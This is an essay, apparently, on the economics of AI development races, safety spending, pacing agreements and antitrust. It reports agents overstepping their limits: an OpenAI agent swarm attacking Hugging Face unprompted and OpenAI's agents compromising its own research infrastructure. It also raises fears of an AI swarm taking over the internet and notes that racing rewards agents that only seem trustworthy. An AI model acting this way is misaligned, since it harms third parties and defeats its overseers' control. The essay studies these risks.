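Safety effort seems the hardest to monitor. A developer can relabel ordinary research as safety research, and much work serves both purposes. Anthropic had to decide how to count such work when it reported devoting about 6 percent of its research computing to safety. A developer could also put the promised amount into projects that achieve little, and an inspector might be able to confirm that the work took place but not whether it made anything safer.

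The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem only because the safety threshold rises without any research on their part. They have to observe each other's speed but don't have to trust each other to do safety research. In reality, developers do much of that research, so a slowdown helps less if they neglect it. In Gan's model, the agreement lasts longer with equal safety research, but only if checking that research raises the cost of inspection by less than 27 percent.

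### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

In July 2026, almost 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about slowing the whole field. According to Fortune (2026), the letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan that September. Amodei said he had changed his mind about a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling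 dangerous ones.

The plan begins with embedded evaluators who have the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what its competitors did. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In the models' terms, evaluators shorten the lag before rivals can see a company's progress, so it makes sense to start with them.

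Other leaders replied within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct. Altman also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He answered the first move with a concrete commitment to let OpenAI be watched, but he did not commit it to any particular speed.

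*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was a bid to shape regulation in their own favor. But we could infer little about their motives from a refusal, since a sincere company may also be unwilling to go first.

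Competition from China limits how far American companies can slow down together. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead. He proposed talks with China but acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. In his November follow-up, he still described a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, and called for legal speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

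Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Competitors that agree to develop or release products more slowly may be illegally restricting output. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that the law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei asked for a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Within days of his essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

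In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together without an agreement because each responds to what it sees the other do. But when racing is also an equilibrium, each firm needs a reason to expect the other to hold back. Public statements can provide one, but the lawsuit challenges those statements. Sharing information about progress could also help, but Felstead lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information as another antitrust concern. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage companies from cooperating, so Felstead recommends official guidance and legal safe harbors for safety work. A speed limit set by law would raise fewer of these problems because companies would be following a rule rather than an agreement with each other.

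## What changes if alignment work makes the product more valuable?

Some alignment work (work on making an AI do what its developers and users intend) also makes the AI more reliable or obedient, and so easier to sell. Competition pushes developers toward this work, so they don't need an agreement with their rivals to do it. Race models mostly leave this possibility out, because in them safety only slows a developer down or uses up its resources.

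### Adding a payback to the 2013 model

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose instead that safety work restores a fraction b of the lost speed, perhaps because an AI that follows instructions is more useful to the team's own engineers. A team's score is then c − (1 − b)s. This extension is only an illustration and does not come from Armstrong and colleagues.

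Take the case where no team knows any capability. A team that cuts its safety by ε now raises its score by only (1 − b)ε, so its expected gain is (1 − b)ε × es/μ. Its expected loss is still ε/n, so the equilibrium safety level becomes

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en(1-b)},$$

with a maximum of 1. This is the original formula with μ/(1 − b) in place of μ. Since μ measures how much teams differ in capability relative to what safety costs them, making safety cheaper has the same effect as spreading the teams further apart. The same substitution works when teams have private or public information. The table shows the results for five teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

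| Speed given back (b) | Safety level, no information | Chance of disaster, no information | Chance of disaster, private information | Chance of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Without information, the teams become completely safe at b = 0.6, although safety still slows them 40 percent as much as it did before. Under public information, safety improves more slowly as b rises, because two teams that know they are nearly level will still cut safety over a small difference in score. Once b passes 1, safety work makes a team faster, so every team does all of it.

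Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) allow for a benefit of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They point out that a race to the bottom can happen even if safety work speeds a company up, as long as it adds less speed than other uses of the money would.

### Why customers might pay for safety

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from the ordinary economics of product safety. Customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that sells dangerous products loses its reputation and may face lawsuits or stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years has a reason to be careful. They suggest that these pressures and regulation explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety even though, like AI developers, they profit from reaching the market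 early.

They expected these incentives to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge a complex model, and its developer may not understand it well either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. Market feedback might also come too late if a sudden advance put one company far ahead.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds users to the model. They deal with the same developer over many rounds and can pay to check whether its AI is safe. In the paper's main numerical example, a developer earns 4 from each round in which a user adopts its AI. Safety costs it 0.5 a round, and the penalty for an unsafe AI is only 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. If users check and leave after one bad round, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 once in ten rounds, an average of 0.39 a round.

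Checking therefore makes safety much more profitable, but when developers are safe, checking seems not worth the cost. Users then begin to trust without checking, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. In the simulations, developers stay safe if the cost of checking is low. When a check costs 0.5, safety rises and collapses in cycles. When it costs 1, most users stop checking, developers exploit them, and users eventually stop using the technology. A penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers building safely even if nobody checks. An earlier paper, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), models users who instead base their trust on how well regulators do their job, which also leads to safer AI if regulation isn't too expensive.

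Some failures are easy to check for. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. But finding out whether the same model would help someone build a weapon takes specialists and access that few customers have. Customers' threat to leave also works only if there is a next round, so it can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that ends the game.

### Can competition produce too much safety?

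In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI company that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot to deal with customers, and an agency suffers if the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency can pay for additional safety training, which lowers the cost of such accidents and helps it take business from its competitors.

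Each agency gains partly at the others' expense, so together they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and accidents halve whenever safety training data doubles. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies will want about 53 percent more safety data than is best for their joint profit. This isn't necessarily too much for society, since industry profit leaves out the benefit to consumers.

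The AI company may do too little safety work because the work benefits every agency, but bargaining over fees gives the company only part of that benefit. This matters for race models because they describe the choices of AI developers, and the developer here is the AI company, not the travel agency. Tsoy considers only minor errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

Weak regulation can also reduce safety when a developer and its business customers divide the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. They share revenue, which rises with safety. Suppose they split it equally and, without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.5 and the specialist then raises it to 1. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the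 simplest version of the model. If a regulator now requires the specialist alone to reach 0.9, the developer does best by doing no safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway. Safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both companies avoid this and can leave both better off. The effect doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, which has different costs and includes competition among the customers.

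Reputation also puts unequal pressure on developers. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume that the public watches an established AI company more closely than a new one, and that making a model safer reduces its performance somewhat. The established company must accept that loss, while a newcomer can put more of its training data toward performance. They prove that the newcomer needs only a limited amount of data to match the established company, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. This makes the market more competitive, but the new competitor has less reason to make its model safe.

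Trout reviews the economics of accidents in other industries and finds that competition can lead to too much or too little safety research. If products are close substitutes, a small safety improvement can win many customers, and companies may overspend on it. If safety research has a large fixed cost, more competitors leave each company with fewer sales to spread that cost over, so companies do less of it. They also do less if rivals can copy the results. In a race to be first, a company's investment in safety research depends on whether a dollar spent on it gains more ground than a dollar spent on something else.

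### Failures that customers see and failures they don't

The return on safety research depends heavily on the kind of failure it prevents. Trout's example of a failure that customers notice is hallucination, where a model presents invented claims as fact. Hallucinations cause frequent small losses and discourage banks and other cautious businesses from using AI. A company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so companies have a strong competitive reason to work on them. Protecting against a rare catastrophe gives a company no such advantage, because in most years the catastrophe wouldn't have happened anyway, and customers can't tell whether the company prevented it or was lucky.

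A variation on the extended model shows why it is a mistake to average the two kinds of work. Take the same five teams without information, and suppose that the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow them down because customers pay for it, while any safety beyond that slows them by the full amount. The teams still choose a total of 0.4, as they would if all safety slowed them down. They do the first 0.3 and add only 0.1, which is a form of risk compensation. Total safety depends on the payback from the last unit of safety work rather than the first.

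That result depends on the two kinds of work protecting against the same disaster. If they protect against different ones, and success requires avoiding both, the teams eliminate the danger that customers see and choose 0.4 for the other. The world is then safer overall, but customers' spending has not increased protection against the hidden danger.

Events at AI companies fit this distinction fairly well. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that Anthropic's focus on safety was helping it win large business customers. But a business that wants a predictable model isn't necessarily paying for protection against catastrophe. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team worried that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create bioweapons. Competitors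 were rushing out their own models at the time. A customer who used Claude to write software could not have noticed this danger, and its victims need not have been customers.

Embarrassing public incidents can make safety failures visible. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) attributes Google's improvements partly to high-profile incidents. Before anything goes wrong, companies are hard to compare. In the same evaluation, the average safety scores of the best and worst models differed by 34 points, but with only ten tests per model, the researchers couldn't show that any model was significantly safer or less safe than the others. Customers with less time and expertise would probably find the comparison even harder.

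Customers must also dislike the harm they see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that market competition didn't stop the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms. Users can see what these algorithms show them but keep watching, and part of the damage is to society as a whole.

As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman AI and reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question gave biased decisions as an example of a safety problem. This difference is weak evidence because it depends on a small change in wording and measures opinion rather than spending.

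Misaligned AI can also harm its developer before it harms customers. In 2026, OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks after its own agents compromised its research infrastructure. That halt gave the company a selfish reason to make its agents more obedient. A developer has less reason to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face that year, where another company suffered much of the damage.

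A visible catastrophe could also hurt the whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies realized that one careless operator could ruin them all, and they set up an organization to inspect one another's plants. Trout thinks AI companies share a reputation in the same way. But a shared reputation gives each company only part of the benefit of its own care, so the nuclear companies also needed policing, which they set up only after the accident.

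### When alignment work speeds up capability

Developers are more willing to do alignment work if it makes AI more useful, but such work may also bring dangerous AI closer. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it as a safety technique, to make models behave as people want, but it also helps make the most advanced systems worth building. Trout notes that it remains central to those systems.

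The 2013 model can't represent this problem because it has no dates. Suppose instead that danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In units that are again invented, an hour of capability work widens the gap by 1, while an hour of alignment work adds 1 to safety and b to capability. The hour of alignment work therefore changes the gap by b − 1, which narrows it by 0.4 if b = 0.6 and widens it by 0.2 if b = 1.2.

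Whether the second kind of work is harmful depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the researcher would have spent the hour on capability, the gap would have widened by 1, so alignment work is still much better. If the work instead attracts money and computing power that would not otherwise have gone into AI, it makes the situation worse. Developers are most willing to do alignment work when b is high, but that is also when each hour narrows the gap least.

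If rivals can copy an alignment method, a developer has less incentive to invest in it, but the method still speeds up capabilities. A team gains in the race only from speed its rivals don't also gain. If it publishes an alignment method that makes every developer 10 percent faster, nobody's relative position changes, but they all reach dangerous capabilities sooner. They also all have the safer method, which may make up for the lost time.

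Automated research makes alignment work more valuable to a developer. Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for a human. If alignment work made it safe to remove those waits, each session could fit five times as much work into the same time, which a developer in a race would value highly. But the developer would get the same speed from agents that only seem trustworthy. Competition therefore encourages whatever persuades a company to stop checking its agents, and a company under pressure may be persuaded too easily.

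## How far does competitive safety spending fall below what society would choose?

A common safety rule that was ideal for every developer would still not account for the public's losses. For a social benchmark we need growth models, in which an imaginary planner weighs everyone's gains from a technology against everyone's chance of dying. These models suggest that society should spend far more on AI safety than developers do, unless the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, but how much more depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

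### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a proportion g and carries a chance δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use is worthwhile if

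$$\delta v \le g.$$

Jones puts v, the value of a year of life divided by average consumption, at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year at a 1 percent risk, society should keep using it until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, v is already too high and society should not use the AI at all.

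The value of life relative to consumption, v, rises as consumption grows because extra consumption matters less to those who already have a lot. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three-quarters if γ is 2. A richer person therefore loses less by giving up a dollar, and also has a more enjoyable life to protect. Doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13 if γ is 2, but only to 6.7 if γ is 1.

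Society's choice is very sensitive to γ. With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year and γ = 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the acceptable total risk is 2 percent.

By the same reasoning, poor people should be more willing to take this gamble than rich ones. The wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the least willing, unless they want to win for some reason other than consumption.

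Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk that society should accept for three possible benefits.

| Curvature (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption immediately | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
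| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption to each person. Growth of 10 percent a year raises that value to 341.7 years, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption raises the value only to 350 years, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. Halving the death rate raises it to 458 years, since extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

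Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because so many future people would live longer.

I would not read the 91 percent figure as a recommendation, because Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and notes that many people disagree. Jones also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a society that could make AI safer first would have no reason to accept such a risk.

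### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

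What society should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, a one-time risk δ₀ arrives at the end of a period of T years. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and each further dollar removes less than the one before:

$$\delta(x)=(1-\varphi)\,\delta_0+\varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here x is spending and α is its effectiveness. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, it arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

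| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Society also counts one future generation | 29.5 |

Only the last row counts people who are not yet born. Jones also draws values for the main assumptions at random 10 million times, with risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year across these draws. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk is very low or spending is ineffective.

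The effectiveness of spending is the weakest assumption, since nobody knows what halving the risk from AI would cost. Jones's range is also rather pessimistic, because even at the most effective end, removing most of the removable risk takes a large part of a year's GDP. If the baseline reduction cost a hundredth as much, the same equation would give about 0.9 percent of GDP a year instead of 15.8. So a smaller budget could be the right choice either if safety research works very well or if it hardly works at all.

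The range of risks is less likely to make the benchmark too high. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are well above that range. When Jones draws the risk from between 0 and 10 percent, average spending rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion after considering a wider range of futures, from extinction to explosive growth. According to *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a published lecture from the Australian Treasury, they find that even a low probability of catastrophe can justify substantial spending on safety, and that in some versions people would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

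Growiec and Prettner also find that a higher risk makes people less patient, because they may not live to enjoy what they save. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 100 today. If there is also a 4 percent chance each year that everyone dies, it is worth only 20. People then have less reason to pay for anything that helps them later, including safety research that takes years to work. Society may therefore spend less on reducing other dangers when it faces one it can't reduce.

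### Does slower growth make society safer?

Society can also choose how fast technology advances. Like Gan's model of the takeoff period, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from having a technology such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing one.

If all risk is state risk, faster growth leaves society exposed to each dangerous level of technology for less time. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level and Ȧ the speed of progress. The total hazard is

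$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

so doubling the speed through any range of technology halves the hazard that society accumulates there. This improves the chance of long-term survival only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever at a dangerous level also makes one certain, however low the yearly risk.

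Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety later. In their model, technology makes the world more dangerous unless a planner gives up some consumption to prevent it. A poor society gives up nothing, so the hazard rises. As the society becomes richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so it gives up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard then falls, fast enough to make permanent survival possible if γ is above 1. This rise and fall is an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which rises as countries industrialize and falls once they can afford to clean up.

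In the illustration, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and rises for roughly 25 more years before falling. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With transition risk, the effect of faster development on the total hazard depends on how much it raises the hazard at each moment. If developing twice as fast doubles the hazard, the total doesn't change, because the danger lasts half as long. If it quadruples the hazard, the total doubles. A planner would respond to the greater danger by spending more on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can make faster growth safer even in the second case. But they assume that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, which is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment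 that every laboratory has to buy.

*Existential Risk and Growth* has since been revised, most recently in January 2026. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the safest growth rate can have a limit if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate is still above zero if there is any state risk.

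This is a weak argument for letting AI developers race, because the results about safety spending assume a planner who balances consumption against risk correctly. Competition is a reason to doubt that anyone is doing so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

The basic result about state risk also holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and accelerating technology lowers the chance of survival from a positive number to zero.

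The timing also differs, because the Kuznets curve depends on society becoming much richer, and at 2 percent growth people become only 3 percent richer during an 18-month takeoff. AI might raise growth far above 2 percent, but the benefits would have to reach people and change what they demanded of governments within months.

Waiting can also be worthwhile because society learns. According to Jones's summary of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), the best time to adopt a technology with large benefits and costs can be later if the costs are irreversible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds that adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is gradual when society learns about the risks over time.

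An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and otherwise causes an irreversible loss of 200. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but reduce the benefits by 5 percent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 95 = 76. If society could instead undo the harm after losing only 10, adopting now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78, slightly more than waiting.

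A firm that received all the benefits but bore only 1 percent of the irreversible loss would value adopting now at 79.6 and waiting at 76, so it would adopt now even without rivals.

### What is the gap between a planner and a firm?

The same difference in whose losses count affects spending. Suppose that spending x lowers the chance of a catastrophe from R to Re^(−ax), where a measures how well the spending works. Someone who counts the catastrophe as a loss of L wants to minimize spending plus expected loss, x + LRe^(−ax). They should stop when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens at

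$$x=\frac{\ln(aLR)}{a}.$$

If a planner counts a loss of V and a firm counts only v, the difference between their spending is

$$\frac{\ln(aVR)-\ln(avR)}{a}=\frac{\ln(V/v)}{a}.$$

For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planner's loss is $100 trillion and the firm's is $1 trillion, so that V/v = 100, and that every $10 billion of spending halves the risk.

| Initial risk | Planner spends | Firm spends | Gap | Risk left by planner | Risk left by firm |
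|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $104 billion | $38 billion | $66 billion | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| 10% | $94 billion | $28 billion | $66 billion | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| 1% | $61 billion | $0 | $61 billion | 0.014% | 1% |

The initial risk, R, doesn't affect the gap in the first two rows because the firm always stops spending when risk falls to 1.4 percent and the planner when it falls to 0.014 percent. If the initial risk doubles, both spend $10 billion more on one extra halving. The gap is the cost of the 6.6 halvings needed to get from 1.4 to 0.014 percent.

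This stops being true when the initial risk is already below the firm's stopping point, as in the last row. The firm then spends nothing, so the gap equals the planner's entire spending. Jones's baseline is probably an example. There, the first dollar of mitigation prevents about $4 of expected loss to society, so a firm that counted less than about a quarter of the loss would spend nothing.

The gap in risk is also much larger than the gap in spending. At an initial risk of 10 percent, the planner spends a little over three times as much as the firm but leaves a hundredth of the risk. The loss to society may be more than 100 times what the firm counts. If each of about 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, the loss is $3,400 trillion, or 3,400 times what the firm counts. The gap in spending would then rise only to $117 billion, but the firm would leave 3,400 times as much risk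 as the planner.

Competition widens the gap. The example so far has assumed that a dollar of safety work costs the firm only that dollar. If the work also slows the firm down, and the lost chance of winning is worth another dollar, the firm stops one halving earlier and spends $10 billion less. Removing the race would recover that $10 billion but leave the original gap of $66 billion. Most of the shortfall in this example therefore comes from the public's losses rather than the race, though a more decisive race would change the proportions.

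Governments may not count the full loss that the planner counts, either. The Australian Treasury's lecture describes human survival as a global public good, which every country has a reason to let others pay for. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if its government counted only their lives and valued all lives equally, it would count about 4 percent of the world's loss. In the example, its spending would then be $46 billion below the planner's.

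### How much do developers spend?

The best recent figure for a developer is Anthropic's 6 percent of research computing, which isn't directly comparable with a share of GDP. But at that share, AI developers would have to spend a sixth of GDP on research computing for their safety computing to reach even 1 percent of GDP, and they spend far less. Their spending on safety computing is therefore well below most of Jones's benchmarks.

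That figure is weak evidence about the industry, because it covers one company for one week and leaves out salaries. It may also include work on problems that have little to do with extinction. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's models is an assumption of the scenario, so it isn't evidence of what developers spend.

Promises and proposals have been much higher. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 that, over four years, it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A pledge doesn't show what a company later spent, and neither figure comes from a calculation of how much society would choose to spend.

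Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a broader estimate by Toby Ord, that about $100 million a year was spent specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds as of 2020. They think this greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and most work that also prevents smaller disasters. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 also counts more than research spending, since it includes the nearly 4 percent of GDP that the United States lost in economic activity. If a developer delays a profitable model to make it safer, the lost income is part of society's safety spending even though it isn't in any safety budget.

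Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax might have to raise more than the gap. In the example with a 10 percent initial risk, if public and private safety work are interchangeable, the firm will cut its own spending by a dollar for every public dollar until it spends nothing. The first $28 billion of public money would then add no safety, and the government would have to spend the planner's full $94 billion to close the $66 billion gap.

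## What if there is no finish line or single prize?

Many race models assume that one developer finishes first and wins all, or nearly all, of the prize. The race in the 2013 model ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI, and the race in Tan's model ends with the first deployment. If AI development has no such moment, developers have less to gain from cutting back on safety.

### The case against a finish line

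Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI competition between the United States and China has no end point comparable to the Moon landing. Both countries will keep adding capabilities, and any lead will bring only temporary advantages. A country could win permanently only by using its lead to disable its rival, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of either.

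Their main reason is that AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train models on a rival's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had done this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

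Some technological leads last much longer. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. A lead in computing power may be more like these.

Arbel and Tokson see little to stop customers in commercial markets from switching between AI models. So far, more than one company is winning. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. But catching up on tests doesn't immediately bring customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They add that by August 2026 the best Chinese models could do many of the tasks behind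 Anthropic's growth.

### Could a small lead become decisive?

The strongest argument for a finish line is that AI may soon automate AI research, so that the leader's models build even better ones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects this to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A company can also use its new models before its competitors can. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's Codex product, who said that early access to the Astra model let the company bring some plans forward by six months.

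A lead can become decisive even if it stays the same length in time. Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader, three months later. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, measured in invented units, under different assumptions about how capability affects research speed.

| Months from now | Research speed never changes | Doubling capability doubles research speed | Doubling capability quadruples research speed |
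|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 4.00 |

In the last column, the ratio grows without limit as month nine approaches, although the follower is still only three months behind.

Arbel and Tokson reply that research usually has diminishing returns and that hardware and electricity will limit progress. Followers would then catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that the pattern in the last column could continue for long. But even a brief advantage would be enough if the leader could use it to disable its rivals.

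Arbel and Tokson also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. They object that deploying it before solving alignment would be reckless, which is a reason not to race but doesn't show that there is no prize.

### How long are the leads?

Followers are a few months behind, according to public evidence from 2025 and 2026, and there is no clear sign that the delay is growing. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes models that anyone can download and counts the days since a public proprietary model first matched each one's score. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later estimated four months for the period since January 2026.

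These figures depend heavily on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on one popular index but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

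They also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. A leader deciding whether to race cares more about how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese labs would need nearly nine months from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to match it.

The leading American companies are closer together. In the same analysis, Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's index was rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14. If those trends had continued, Anthropic would have pulled away, but by late November their best public models were tied, according to Parekh.

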